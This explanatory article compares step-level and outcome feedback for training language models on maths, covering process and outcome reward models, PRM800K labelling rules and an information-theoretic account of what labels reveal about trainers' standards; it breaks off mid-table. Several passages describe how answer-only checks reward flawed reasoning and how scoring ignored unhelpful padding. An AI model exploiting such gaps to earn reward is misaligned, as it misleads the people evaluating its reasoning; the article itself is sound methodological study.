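# Step-level and outcome feedback: what each reveals about a trainer's standards of reasoning

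## What are step-level and outcome feedback, and what is a trainer's reasoning norm?

Given a mathematics problem, a large language model can write out intermediate steps before it states an answer, which researchers call step-by-step or chain-of-thought reasoning. Outcome feedback is the trainer's verdict on the final answer only, usually "correct" or "incorrect". Step-level feedback is a verdict on each step of the written solution, and is often called process feedback or process supervision in the literature.

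Two sets of experiments shaped the subject. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) repeated the comparison on MATH, a harder collection, with a stronger model and far more human labels.

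Steps are defined by convention. In both experiments, a line break ends a step, and Lightman and colleagues first tuned their model to format its solutions that way. Other projects split solutions at sentences or have a second model split them. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) warn that step size can therefore vary between models. When a long step is marked wrong, the verdict doesn't identify which part was at fault.

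### A right answer with a bad step

Uesato and colleagues print a problem about a man named Tyrion, who changes his face mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly starts by multiplying three outings by two masks to get 6 masks a day. It then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", but still multiplies 6 by 2 and gets the right answer, 12.

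An outcome check compares 12 with the reference answer and passes the whole solution, including the nonsense. A rater who judges steps passes the first line and rejects the second. Uesato and colleagues chose this example because it was bad, and it came from a model trained only on final answers, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. They are common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark in which 51.8% of the correct answers to one set of olympiad-level problems came with invalid reasoning.

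Both multiplications in the face-mask solution are correct, so a rater who checked only the arithmetic, or a program that checked only the intermediate numbers, could have passed the second line too. The person who rejected it also required the sentences around the numbers to make sense. The rejection is therefore evidence about that person's standards of reasoning as well as about the solution.

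### The policy and the reward model

The policy, which Lightman and colleagues call the generator, is the model that writes the solutions. It takes the problem and the steps so far and produces the next step. A reward model is a second model that learns from verdicts on existing solutions and then scores new ones. Training and search need far more verdicts than people can supply. Uesato and colleagues had human step labels for 1,560 solutions, while their policy wrote 96 solutions for each problem.

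An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels that mark final answers as right or wrong. In mathematics these labels are easy to produce, because a program can compare each final answer with the known one. The trainer applies a solution's label to every step or token in it, and the ORM learns to predict that label from the text up to that point. Its score partway through a solution estimates the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. Lightman and colleagues used the score at the last token as the score for the whole solution.

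A process reward model (PRM) learns from judgments of individual steps, and both teams hired people to make them. DeepMind's raters saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. All earlier steps were labelled "correct", and that step and all later ones "incorrect". OpenAI's raters labelled steps positive, negative or neutral, and also stopped at the first bad step. Labelling steps in order and stopping at the first one judged wrong is called first-error labelling.

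Both kinds of reward model can score every step, so they are easy to confuse, but they are trained on different labels. The face-mask solution has two lines of working and a third line stating the answer. An ORM trained with DeepMind's method would be given the label "correct" for all three lines. A PRM would be given "correct" for the first line and "incorrect" for the other two, even though the third line contains only the right answer.

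The training rule itself is nearly the same for both. In the form that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives for two-valued labels, each scored position contributes a loss of

−[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

where y is the label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and p is the probability of "correct" that the reward model predicts. Training adjusts the reward model to make the total loss small, and a confident wrong prediction costs the most. For an ORM, y has the same value all the way through a solution. For a PRM it can change from one step to the next.

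To rank whole solutions, a PRM's step scores have to become one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

They read the product as the probability that every step is correct. A longer solution therefore scores lower even when none of its steps looks worse. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77, and ten give 0.60. Using the minimum, which is the score of the weakest step, avoids this. The choice made little difference in their tests, where the product picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems and the minimum for 77.6%.

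The team also had to decide how to count neutral labels, which raters could give to a step that was technically valid but a poor suggestion. Counting neutral as good gave the 78.2%, while counting it as bad gave 77.4%. The choice had little effect on accuracy, but it also settled whether a valid step that makes no progress is a fault, and the team made it after the raters had finished.

### Two uses of a reward model

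The simpler use is best-of-N selection. The policy writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues did this with up to 1,860 solutions per problem. Uesato and colleagues used a variant with 96 solutions. They added up the scores of all solutions that shared a final answer, chose the answer with the largest total, and kept the highest-scoring solution that reached it. Neither version changes the policy, so the reward model's standards affect only which of its solutions a user sees.

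Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The DeepMind experiments used expert iteration, which alternates between searching for good solutions with the current policy and training the policy to imitate them. The type of feedback determines which solutions the search selects. In the purest outcome version, there is no reward model, and the policy can be trained on any solution with the right answer, including the face-mask solution. With an ORM, the search generates 96 complete solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. With a PRM, it generates 96 candidates for the next step, keeps the best, and continues from there for at most 15 steps. Any standard the PRM has learned therefore influences every step the policy is trained to imitate.

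Uesato and colleagues also classify imitating human-written solutions as process-based. This method uses demonstrations, not verdicts, but a demonstration also shows what its author thinks a good step looks like.

### Reasoning norms

A trainer is whoever decides which verdicts a model will learn from, usually a research team that hires raters to apply its standards. A reasoning norm is a standard by which a trainer accepts or rejects a step. It helps to distinguish four kinds, which can be illustrated with invented steps for the face-mask problem.

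| Kind of norm | What the trainer asks of a step | A step that fails on this count alone |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Is what it states correct, and does it follow? | "Three outings at two masks each make 5 masks a day." |
| Ease of checking | Can a reader confirm it quickly from what is on the page? | "So he uses 12 masks", as the opening line, with no working |
| Progress | Does it bring the solution closer? | "Going out three times a day means three outings each day." |
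| Manner | Is it worded and laid out acceptably? | "lol ok so 3 times 2 is 6 masks a day" |

Lee and Hockenmaier use slightly different criteria. Their groundedness (agreement with the facts given in the problem) and validity (no error in the step itself) both fall under truth. Their utility is progress, which researchers measure either by whether the step lies on a known solution path or by the chance of reaching the right answer from there. Their fourth criterion is coherence, meaning that earlier steps supply what the current one needs. The step "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if 42 hasn't appeared before, even if the sum is correct. Coherence is closest to ease of checking. Lee and Hockenmaier consider it more subjective than the other criteria, and cite two annotation projects that disagreed over whether an explanation needed the line "A part of something is present in that something".

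A step can be true without making progress, or false and still part of a solution that reaches the right answer, as Tyrion's was. Trainers also combine these standards differently. Under DeepMind's instructions, a step was a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. This definition covers truth and a weak form of progress, but not manner or how hard a step is to check. OpenAI's rules for PRM800K, its public collection of about 800,000 step labels, called for steps that were correct, easy to verify and appropriate in context, and reserved the top mark for steps that also made progress.

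A single label usually does not record which norm produced it. A rater could have rejected the line because "There are 2 days in a day" is false or because "goes out 6 face masks" is barely grammatical, but the reward model receives only the label "incorrect."

### Disclosure

Disclosure is the reduction in a learner's uncertainty about which reasoning norms the trainer holds. If N stands for the trainer's unknown norms and F for the feedback, information theory gives it a standard form:

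disclosure = H(N) − H(N | F)

H(N) is the learner's uncertainty before the feedback, measured in bits, and H(N | F) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after it.

Suppose a learner thinks its trainer is equally likely to be one who checks only arithmetic or one who also wants the sentences to make sense. The learner then has one bit of uncertainty about its trainer. Both trainers would mark the answer 12 as correct, so an outcome label doesn't help the learner tell them apart. Only the second would reject the line about two days in a day, so a step label on that line gives the learner the full bit. If the line had instead been "3 × 2 = 5", both trainers would reject it, and the label would show exactly where the solution went wrong but not which trainer was judging. A step label can therefore locate an error without revealing the trainer's norm, though it often does both.

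The learner can be a model in training or a person reading a published dataset. The trainer doesn't have to intend to reveal the norm, or even be able to put it into words.

### From the instructions to the policy

A trainer's reasoning norm can be found in four places: the written instructions, the labels, the reward model trained on the labels, and the policy trained with the reward model. Each place after the first reflects the norm only through the one before it, and at each stage parts of the norm can be lost or something the trainer didn't intend can be added.

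Raters follow instructions to produce the labels, and instructions shape what people produce. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) compared the examples in the instructions for several question-writing tasks with the questions that crowdworkers then wrote. In one dataset, "What is" appeared in 57% of the instruction examples and 48% of the collected questions. In five others, the dominant pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the instruction examples. Rating steps is a different job from writing questions, but worked examples seem likely to influence raters in a similar way.

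Raters also apply norms of their own. Uesato and colleagues show a solution to a problem about starfish, sea horses and clownfish. Every calculation in it is right, but an annotator marked it as faulty because of a blank line before the final answer. The researchers say they would have accepted the solution, and their definition of a major mistake doesn't cover blank lines. The annotator was rating finished solutions, and the rating wasn't part of the training data. The same mistake in a training label would have taught a reward model a norm about presentation that none of the researchers held.

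A reward model's judgments can also reflect its pretraining, since it nearly always starts as a pretrained language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama language models. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The difference appeared again when the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and it was hard to train away. These models score whole responses for general preference, and the study did not look at reasoning steps. But PRMs also start from models that have already been trained. OpenAI's large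 PRM started from the base version of GPT-4, and DeepMind's started from an ORM, which had already learned from final answers. A norm that appears in a PRM may therefore come from this earlier training rather than from the step labels.

For the last handover there is a formula. Christian and colleagues give the policy at which reinforcement learning aims, when a penalty holds it near its starting point:

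π_new(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes solution y to problem x, r is the reward, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If two solutions have equal reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the new policy as under the base policy. A norm that doesn't affect the reward therefore has no influence on the policy's choice between them, however plainly the instructions state it. Actual training only approximates this result and can also fail in other ways.

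A claim supported at one place therefore needs separate evidence at the next. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work by Lightman and colleagues, said that step feedback directly trains a model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans". But the experiments kept the policy fixed and used the step labels to train only the reward model. Uesato and colleagues did use step feedback to train the policy, though on easier problems and with far fewer labels.

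## How much more does a step label tell a learner than a verdict on the answer?

A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" carries at most one bit of information, and it carries the full bit only if the learner assigned both verdicts equal probability. When a policy solves 90% of its problems, the learner can usually predict the verdict, and the average falls to 0.47 bits.

A first-error label has more possible values. On a solution with n steps, the rater can place the first error at any of the n steps or find none, so the label carries at most

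log₂(n + 1)

bits. For ten steps that is 3.46 bits. The neutral labels in OpenAI's data raise the ceiling further. Each step before the first error can be positive or neutral, which gives 2,047 possible labellings of a ten-step solution, or almost 11 bits. Counting neutral as positive brings the ceiling back down to 3.46.

Lightman and colleagues gave an account of the difference without counting bits. On a correct solution, they wrote, both kinds of feedback convey the same thing, namely that every step is right. On an incorrect one, both reveal that there is at least one mistake, and step feedback adds where it is. In information terms this is a sum:

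H(first error) = H(any error) + P(error) · H(location | error)

Suppose half of all ten-step solutions contain an error, and the first error is equally likely to fall at any step. The step label then conveys 1 + 0.5 × 3.32 = 2.66 bits, against 1 bit for a reliable verdict on the whole solution. If only a tenth of solutions contain an error, the figures fall to 0.80 and 0.47 bits. Most of the advantage comes from wrong solutions, so the team mainly showed raters "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which its best PRM at the time had scored highly. The answer check had already shown that these solutions were wrong, and the raters had to locate the errors.

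The claim about correct solutions holds only if the outcome verdict depends on the reasoning. An automatic check tests only the final answer, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge and the face-mask solution shows.

An outcome can be more detailed than a verdict of right or wrong. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) treats it as the sum of the rewards for all the steps. If each of ten steps earns 0 or 1, the sum has 11 possible values and can carry at most 3.46 bits, the same as a first-error label. But the sum gives the number of bad steps and not their location, so the two signals carry different information despite their equal capacity.

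### Information about the solution and information about the trainer

The location of an error is a fact about the solution, whereas disclosure concerns the trainer's norm N. Because the learner can already see the problem x and the solution s, the formula for disclosure should hold both fixed. With L for the label, it becomes the conditional mutual information

I(N; L | x, s) = H(L | x, s) − H(L | x, s, N)

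The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the label before it arrives. The second is the uncertainty about the label that would remain, on average, if the learner knew the norm. Mutual information is symmetric, so the difference between them is also the average amount by which the label reduces the learner's uncertainty about the norm.

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) uses the same quantity to decide which example a learner should ask about next. The best example is one where the learner is very unsure of the label because each hypothesis predicts a label confidently but the hypotheses disagree.

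If an answer key fixes the label, all candidate norms predict the same verdict, so the two terms are equal and disclosure is zero. This holds even if the learner doesn't know the answer and the verdict may therefore carry a full bit about the problem. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out conditions under which an outcome verdict can also carry indirect information about which steps were valid, but a step's validity is a fact about the solution, not about the trainer's norms.

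Disclosure is also zero for a step that every trainer would reject, such as "3 × 2 = 5". *Activized Learning* (2011) uses the term "region of disagreement" for the set of examples on which the remaining hypotheses disagree. Outside this region, the learner can work out the label without asking, so seeing it adds nothing. A very large collection of step labels could therefore disclose little about the trainer if nearly all its steps were either flawless or plainly wrong.

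### An illustration with three norms

The following example is invented, and its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. A learner considers three norms that its trainer might hold:

- Norm A rejects only false steps and dead ends.
- Norm B also rejects steps that a reader can't check quickly without paper. (OpenAI's labelling instructions contained a real rule of this kind, with a limit of 30 seconds.)
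- Norm C rejects any inference that the solution doesn't justify in writing.

The learner starts with equal belief in all three, which is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty. It also assumes the rater enters the wrong label 10% of the time.

The rater first sees a true step that combines several lines of algebra into one without showing the working, so checking it requires paper. The step is acceptable under norm A but not under B or C. The rater labels it bad. By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies its belief in each norm by the probability of a "bad" label under that norm (0.1 for A and 0.9 for each of B and C) and rescales the results to add up to one.

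Another solution quotes a standard identity, sin²x + cos²x = 1, without proof. A and B accept this step because a reader can confirm it at a glance, but C rejects it. The rater labels it good, so the learner multiplies its weights on A, B and C by 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1.

| Feedback so far | Norm A | Norm B | Norm C | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 bits |
| Step that needs paper: bad | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.24 bits |
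| Standard identity: good | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.87 bits |
| Final answer: correct | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.87 bits |

Each step label shifts the odds between any two norms that disagree about the step by a factor of nine. The verdict on the final answer doesn't shift the odds between norms at all, and a thousand more verdicts like it wouldn't either.

Disclosure is an average over the possible labels, so a single label can reduce uncertainty by more or less than that. Before the rater judged the first step, the expected reduction was 0.48 bits. The actual reduction was 0.34 bits because the label was "bad", which two of the three norms predicted. A "good" label would have removed 0.72 bits. A label can even increase uncertainty. If the rater now accepted another step that needs paper, perhaps by mistake, the learner's uncertainty would rise from 0.87 bits back to 1.24.

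Rater errors also reduce the maximum information a label can carry. At a 10% error rate, a good-or-bad label can carry at most 0.53 bits, however well someone chooses the step. At 30%, the maximum is 0.12 bits.

First-error labelling can mislead a learner. If both steps had appeared in the same solution, with the hard algebra first, the rater would have stopped at the algebra and never judged the identity. DeepMind's method would then have marked the identity "incorrect" automatically. A learner that mistook this label for the rater's opinion would have moved in the wrong direction, towards norm C. Strict trainers also leave more of each solution unjudged, because they find a first error sooner.

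The calculation also depends on the list of candidates. If the trainer's real norm were a fourth norm, the learner would still divide its belief among A, B and C and could become confident in a wrong one.

### Feedback as a choice among options

The example assumed an error rate. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a general model of where such errors come from and what different kinds of feedback have in common. The paper is about robots that learn from people, but its model applies fairly easily to language models.

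"Reward-rational (implicit) choice" treats all feedback as a roughly rational choice from a set of options, given the reward function the person has in mind. The option set C may be explicit, as when someone compares two recorded movements, or implicit, as when someone gives one demonstration out of all those they could have given. A grounding function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, because reward functions score behaviour and can't directly score a sentence or a press of the off button.

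The probability that the person chooses option c* is

P(c* | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

where the sum runs over all options c in C. (If an option corresponds to several possible behaviours, the formula uses their average reward.) The number β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the least committal description of someone who settles for an option that is good enough on average. The learner then applies Bayes' rule, as in the three-norm example. In fact, a 10% error rate is what the formula gives for two options whose rewards differ by 1, with β at about 2.2.

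A person watching a robot can press its off button or do nothing. Pressing the button corresponds to choosing the robot's movement so far, followed by standing still. The learner can infer that the person preferred that outcome to what the robot was about to do.

Of the examples Jeon and colleagues give, reward and punishment are the closest to a good-or-bad label, but their grounding is less obvious. Studies have found that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it. Jeon and colleagues therefore translate "+1" into what the robot did and "−1" into what the person had expected it to do. Applied to reasoning, a "bad" label would mean that the rater had a better step in mind, which the learner never sees. Two raters with the same norm could also disagree because one expects more from the model.

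The paper sketches a hypothetical type of feedback about part of a behaviour, called "credit assignment". The person sees a whole trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) and picks the segment with the highest reward from all segments of a given length. Each segment stands for itself. Like a step label, the choice points to a place in the sequence, but it identifies the best part rather than the first fault.

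A closer match to first-error labelling appears in Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. In their model of an emergency stop, a person looks at the robot's planned trajectory and chooses the point t at which it should end. The option "stop at t" stands for the trajectory up to t:

P(t) = exp(β · r(first t steps)) / Σ exp(β · r(first k steps))

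with the sum over all possible stopping points k, including stopping before the first step. To apply this to a four-step solution, let each step add 1 to the reward until the first error, and let the error and every later step subtract 1. Suppose a lenient norm finds the first error at step 3 and a strict norm finds it at step 2. With β = 2, a rater with the lenient norm stops after step 2 with probability 0.76, and a rater with the strict norm does so with probability 0.10. Seeing a rater stop there favours the lenient norm by about seven to one. The model also predicts that a rater who slips will usually miss by one step, which seems more realistic than a flat error rate.

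### The type of feedback as evidence

When a robot accepts several kinds of feedback, people also have to choose which kind to give. Jeon and colleagues call this "meta-choice" and model it with the same formula they use for choices within one kind of feedback. In their model, a person is more likely to choose a kind of feedback if its options lead to behaviour with a higher reward.

One test of the idea used a simulated grid where a robot must reach a goal and avoid lava. The simulated person could switch the robot off or correct its path. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so switching off was the better choice. A learner that considered the unused option became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the feedback given. In another layout, a correction was better, and the person's choice not to switch the robot off showed how much reaching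 the goal mattered. The learner that considered unused options behaved better in new grids, and its advantage grew as the simulated person chose between the two types of feedback more rationally.

Verdicts from an answer key reveal nothing about the trainer's standards of reasoning, but the trainer's decision to use them might. A trainer who has an answer key and still pays people to judge steps probably cares about something the key can't measure, while a trainer who uses only the key may not.

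The inference is weak, however, because people choose feedback for other reasons too. Step labels cost more than answer checks, for example, and Jeon and colleagues say that the person's effort could be added to their model. In another simulation, they found that a learner does badly if it reads meaning into the choice of feedback type when the person chose at random. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first error to keep the comparison with outcome feedback simple and the labelling cost similar. Someone who took that decision as a norm might wrongly conclude that OpenAI didn't care about steps after a mistake.

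### When raters make mistakes

Feedback with more options can convey more information, but it also gives the person more ways to choose badly. Jeon and colleagues found in simulations that demonstrations taught a robot most at the beginning, when it knew little, and that comparisons between two trajectories became more useful later. Ghosal and colleagues showed that this order doesn't always hold. In their simulations, demonstrations were the most informative type of feedback when the person was highly rational, but comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when the person was more error-prone, even when β was the same for both types of feedback.

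Their explanation is that many possible demonstrations reveal little about the reward, and an erratic person choosing from the whole range often gives one of these. A comparison has only two options, and the learner can choose a pair for which either answer would be useful.

A first-error label on ten steps has eleven possible values and an answer verdict has two, but judging steps is harder than comparing an answer with a key. If raters make many mistakes, the label will convey much less about the solution than the maximum of 3.46 bits. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe this trade-off in general terms in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They write that feedback on individual steps is much easier to learn from, but often impractical or tedious for people to give. Even an unreliable step label reveals something about the trainer's standards of reasoning,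 as long as its errors aren't completely random, while an answer key reveals nothing about them even when it is always correct.

A learner also needs to estimate its raters' reliability reasonably well, and Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating it does more harm than underestimating it. They proved that when a person makes a poor choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the learner's assumed reliability, β, rises. Suppose the trainer in the three-norm example actually held norm A, and the first "bad" label was a slip. A learner that assumed a 10% error rate would still give norm A a 5% chance. A learner that assumed a 1% error rate would give it a 0.5% chance and need more evidence to recover from the slip.

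In a study with seven people, the researchers made demonstrations hard by making the controls slippery, and kept comparisons easy. Estimating β from each person's data improved learning from demonstrations and did not worsen learning from comparisons. The study is small, and it measured β by asking people to pursue a reward function the researchers already knew. A laboratory could similarly have raters label solutions under a norm it specifies, but that would measure how well they apply an assigned norm, not how consistently they apply their own.

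### What a bare label leaves out

A rater who rejects the hard algebra step could also write, "I can't check this without paper." In the three-norm example, that comment would point to norm B. If the learner considered the stated reason 90% reliable and split the remaining 10% between A and C, its uncertainty would fall from 1.58 bits to 0.57. The two step labels together reduced it only to 0.87.

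A label judges one step without identifying the feature that led to the verdict, as a reason would. A learner with only labels has to infer that feature and can pick the wrong one. Kaufmann and colleagues report this problem for pairwise comparisons, where each label contains so little information that a reward model can credit irrelevant features. Step labels are more specific than comparisons of whole trajectories, but the learner still has to infer which feature of the step mattered.

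In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that feedback about features teaches well. They simulated six kinds of feedback in ten control tasks, mostly walking robots and driving. One kind, which they call descriptive, scored a whole group of similar situations and actions, and another compared two such groups. These two generally gave the best results, although demonstrations did better in a swimming task. However, the simulated teachers computed their scores from the true reward function, whereas real people would have to recognise the groups and then judge them consistently.

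Written feedback is also a choice among alternatives, as Jeon and colleagues use the term, so what the person didn't write can matter. Their example is the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves obeys it, but a person who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so. Similarly, a rater who writes only that a step is hard to check could have called it false but didn't, a contrast the learner doesn't get from a bare "bad".

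Standard training discards most of the information in a written critique. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much they compress a judgment, from training on the full text of a critique to reducing a comparison of two responses to a single number. Process supervision lies in between, because it keeps a score for each step but drops the words. *Text2Grad* (2025) makes the same criticism of process reward models, whose scores show where a problem is but can't explain it. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that even when a reward model writes out its reasoning before giving a score, training typically keeps only the score.

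It is less clear how much a learner gains from a written explanation. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) took training problems that models still failed in all four attempts after reinforcement learning, and asked the models to revise their solutions using one of three kinds of critique. The first stated only whether the solution was right or wrong, the second added the correct answer, and the third evaluated the solution step by step. All three led to some successful revisions, even the verdict alone, so part of the benefit came from trying again with a verdict in view and not from an explanation. The experiment measured whether models solved the problems and did not test what they learned about the critic's standards.

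Critiques are imperfect evidence too. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained to respond to critiques may follow them even when they are wrong. A rater may also reject a step on instinct and find a reason afterwards, so that the critique clearly states a norm that played no part in the decision. The example above assumed that the critique was 90% reliable. At 50%, it would leave 1.5 bits of uncertainty, more than the first bare label did. Tayal and colleagues say it is an open problem how much signal survives when a full critique is reduced to a single number, and suggest measuring it with rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression.

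## What standards did human labellers apply to reasoning steps, and did they agree?

OpenAI and DeepMind wrote different rules for their raters, which would produce different labels for some steps. OpenAI's rules are much longer and include examples of doubtful cases, while DeepMind's central rule is a single sentence. Both checked their raters' work, but only DeepMind reported how often two raters agreed.

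### How OpenAI collected its labels

OpenAI trained on roughly 800,000 PRM800K labels, which cover about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. The public release is larger, with 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, because it also includes quality-control questions and solutions that labellers couldn't finish rating.

In the first of two labelling phases, which supplied about 5% of the labels, labellers rated several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from one they had accepted. If every candidate was bad, they could write a step themselves. Because every step had been approved or written by a person, 85.1% of phase 1 solutions ended correctly. But Lightman and colleagues describe solutions that got stuck in endless runs of reasonable remarks and made "frustratingly slow progress towards a solution".

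In phase 2, the policy wrote whole solutions in advance and labellers stopped at the first bad step. The team selected convincing wrong-answer solutions over ten rounds, using a PRM to rank them and retraining it between rounds. The 13.2% of phase 2 solutions that reached the correct answer were included either deliberately or because the automatic answer check made a mistake. Labellers still marked 74.1% of individual steps as correct.

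This selection makes OpenAI's norms harder to see in the labels. A wrong-answer solution nearly always contains a real error, which almost any trainer would reject. The trainer's particular standards show in the neutral marks, and in cases where a labeller stopped early at a step that was true but unacceptable for some other reason. A reader who knows only that the answer was wrong and that the labeller stopped at step 4 will probably assume step 4 was false. The reader has to check the mathematics to find out that the labeller objected to something else.

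OpenAI also screened its labellers. Researchers prepared 30 problems, marked the steps that someone could reasonably call incorrect, and admitted only labellers who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. They mixed another 10 to 20 such problems into each later round of work. They removed labellers whose quality slipped too far, and used common mistakes to teach the others.

These checks measured whether labellers agreed with the researchers. They would have excluded careless people, but also careful people with different standards, so the remaining labels should reflect OpenAI's standards better than an unscreened group's would. Lightman and colleagues don't report how often labellers agreed with each other, but other researchers could calculate this from the released data, because all labellers received the same quality-control problems and each label includes an anonymous labeller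 ID.

### What OpenAI asked for

Phase 2 labellers rated each step Great, Okay or Bad. The paper calls these labels positive, neutral and negative, and the data files record them as 1, 0 and −1. A Great step had to be correct, verifiable, appropriate and insightful.

A step counted as verifiable if a labeller could confirm it in no more than about 30 seconds, or somewhat longer if they were rusty on the topic. Labellers could use a calculator for simple arithmetic and look up a theorem if a quick web search would find it. If they felt they needed paper and pencil, they had to mark the step Bad, because the model hadn't explained it well enough.

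The time limit makes the label depend on the reader as well as the step. One solution in Lightman and colleagues' paper uses the Sophie Germain identity, a formula for factorising a⁴ + 4b⁴. A labeller who knows the formula can confirm that step in seconds, but one who doesn't has to look it up. The limit may also have been partly for convenience, since people can't reliably label steps they can't check. OpenAI gave poor explanation as the reason, but a learner with only the labels couldn't distinguish a preference for clear writing from a wish to keep the labelling manageable.

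"Appropriate" meant that the step fitted what came before it. If an earlier mistake had slipped through, a Great step could point it out.

Anything a smart person might reasonably try counted as "insightful", even if it later failed, unless the failure was obvious from the start. OpenAI told labellers that it wanted the model to learn to recover from attempts that don't work right away.

Okay was for steps that were true and reasonable but added nothing, such as repeating the problem, offering encouragement or complaining that the problem was hard. It also covered stalling. In OpenAI's example, which asks for the last digit of 2^10000, a solution might begin by listing 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, with the last digit of each. The first few lines are Great because they help reveal a pattern, but once the model should have noticed it, more such lines are only Okay. OpenAI let labellers put the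 cutoff anywhere between 2^6 and 2^10, so one labeller could rate the true step "2^8 = 256, ends in 6" Great and another could rate it Okay.

A step counted as Bad if it contained even one false statement or was hard to verify. The label also covered gibberish, irrelevant remarks, obvious dead ends, repetitive patterns that should have stopped, and references to a picture that wasn't there.

Another example shows how labellers should treat an omission. The problem is to solve x² + x = 0, and the solution has three lines:

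1. The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0.
2. If x is not 0, we can divide by x to get x + 1 = 0.
3. Answer: x = −1.

The solution misses x = 0. Under OpenAI's rule, lines 1 and 2 are good and only the answer is Bad, because line 2 states nothing false and the model could still have returned to the missing case before presenting its answer as complete. A labeller may still mark line 2 Okay for leaving some confusion about x = 0. A person reading the solution might place the error at line 2, where the solution dropped that case. The location of a "first error" thus depends partly on a convention about omissions.

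OpenAI also explicitly allowed labellers to be inconsistent in grey areas. It told them that the definition of n! could be Great, because remembering it is the start of a solution, or Okay, because everyone knows it. "Hey, listen, this was great!" could be Okay or Bad, depending on what the labeller thought of the tone. Labellers could choose "Unsure" for anything the rules didn't cover, and OpenAI promised to review these cases and update the instructions.

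One record in the published data shows that OpenAI's instructions left room for judgement. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The solution opens by restating the task, which the labeller rated 0 (Okay). The next line proposes to "factor both numbers into prime factors and look for the common ones", which is the method the rest of the solution follows. The labeller rated this line 0 too. The instructions class a restatement as Okay if it adds no insight and sets no direction, but this line does set a direction, so another labeller could have rated it Great. The labeller rejected the third line, which claims that 200,000 = 2⁵ · 10⁴, a product that equals 320,000.

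### Two meanings of "neutral"

Lightman and colleagues describe the middle label, neutral, in two ways. The main text says it "indicates ambiguity", and gives as examples a subtly misleading step and a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. The appendix on labelling describes a neutral step as correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify, and a positive step as one that also makes progress. A neutral label could therefore mean either that the labeller was unsure about the step or that they were sure it was correct but thought it made no progress.

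The instructions and data fit the appendix better. Labellers could choose "Unsure" for cases the rules didn't cover, and in its comment on the 20! record, OpenAI explains that the opening line received a 0 because it isn't incorrect but makes no progress. But line 2 of the x² + x = 0 example could be labelled "Okay" because it might confuse a reader, so some neutral labels probably do mark misleading steps. A learner who treats every 0 as a judgement about progress will sometimes be wrong.

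The PRM learned to predict positive, neutral and negative as separate labels, so its predictions could distinguish a useful step from an unhelpful one. When the team turned these predictions into a score, they counted neutral as positive. Padding a solution with true but unhelpful remarks therefore didn't lower its score, except for the slight penalty that any long solution gets when step scores are multiplied. The researchers had complained about slow progress in phase 1 and written rules against stalling, but their final scores did not measure progress.

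The researchers chose this scoring method because it gave slightly higher final-answer accuracy. When they scored each solution by its weakest step instead, accuracy was 77.8% with neutral steps counted as negative and 77.6% with them counted as positive. Final-answer accuracy therefore gave the researchers little reason to penalise steps that made no progress, and these results don't show that they had stopped caring about progress.

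### Where DeepMind's rule differs

DeepMind's "major mistake" rule covers only false statements and steps the solver must undo. It has no time limit and doesn't penalise idle steps. The following verdicts come from applying each team's written rules to steps from OpenAI's materials. DeepMind's raters never saw these steps.

| Step | DeepMind's rule | OpenAI's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| "200,000 = 2⁵ · 10⁴" | Major mistake, because it is false | Bad, because it is false |
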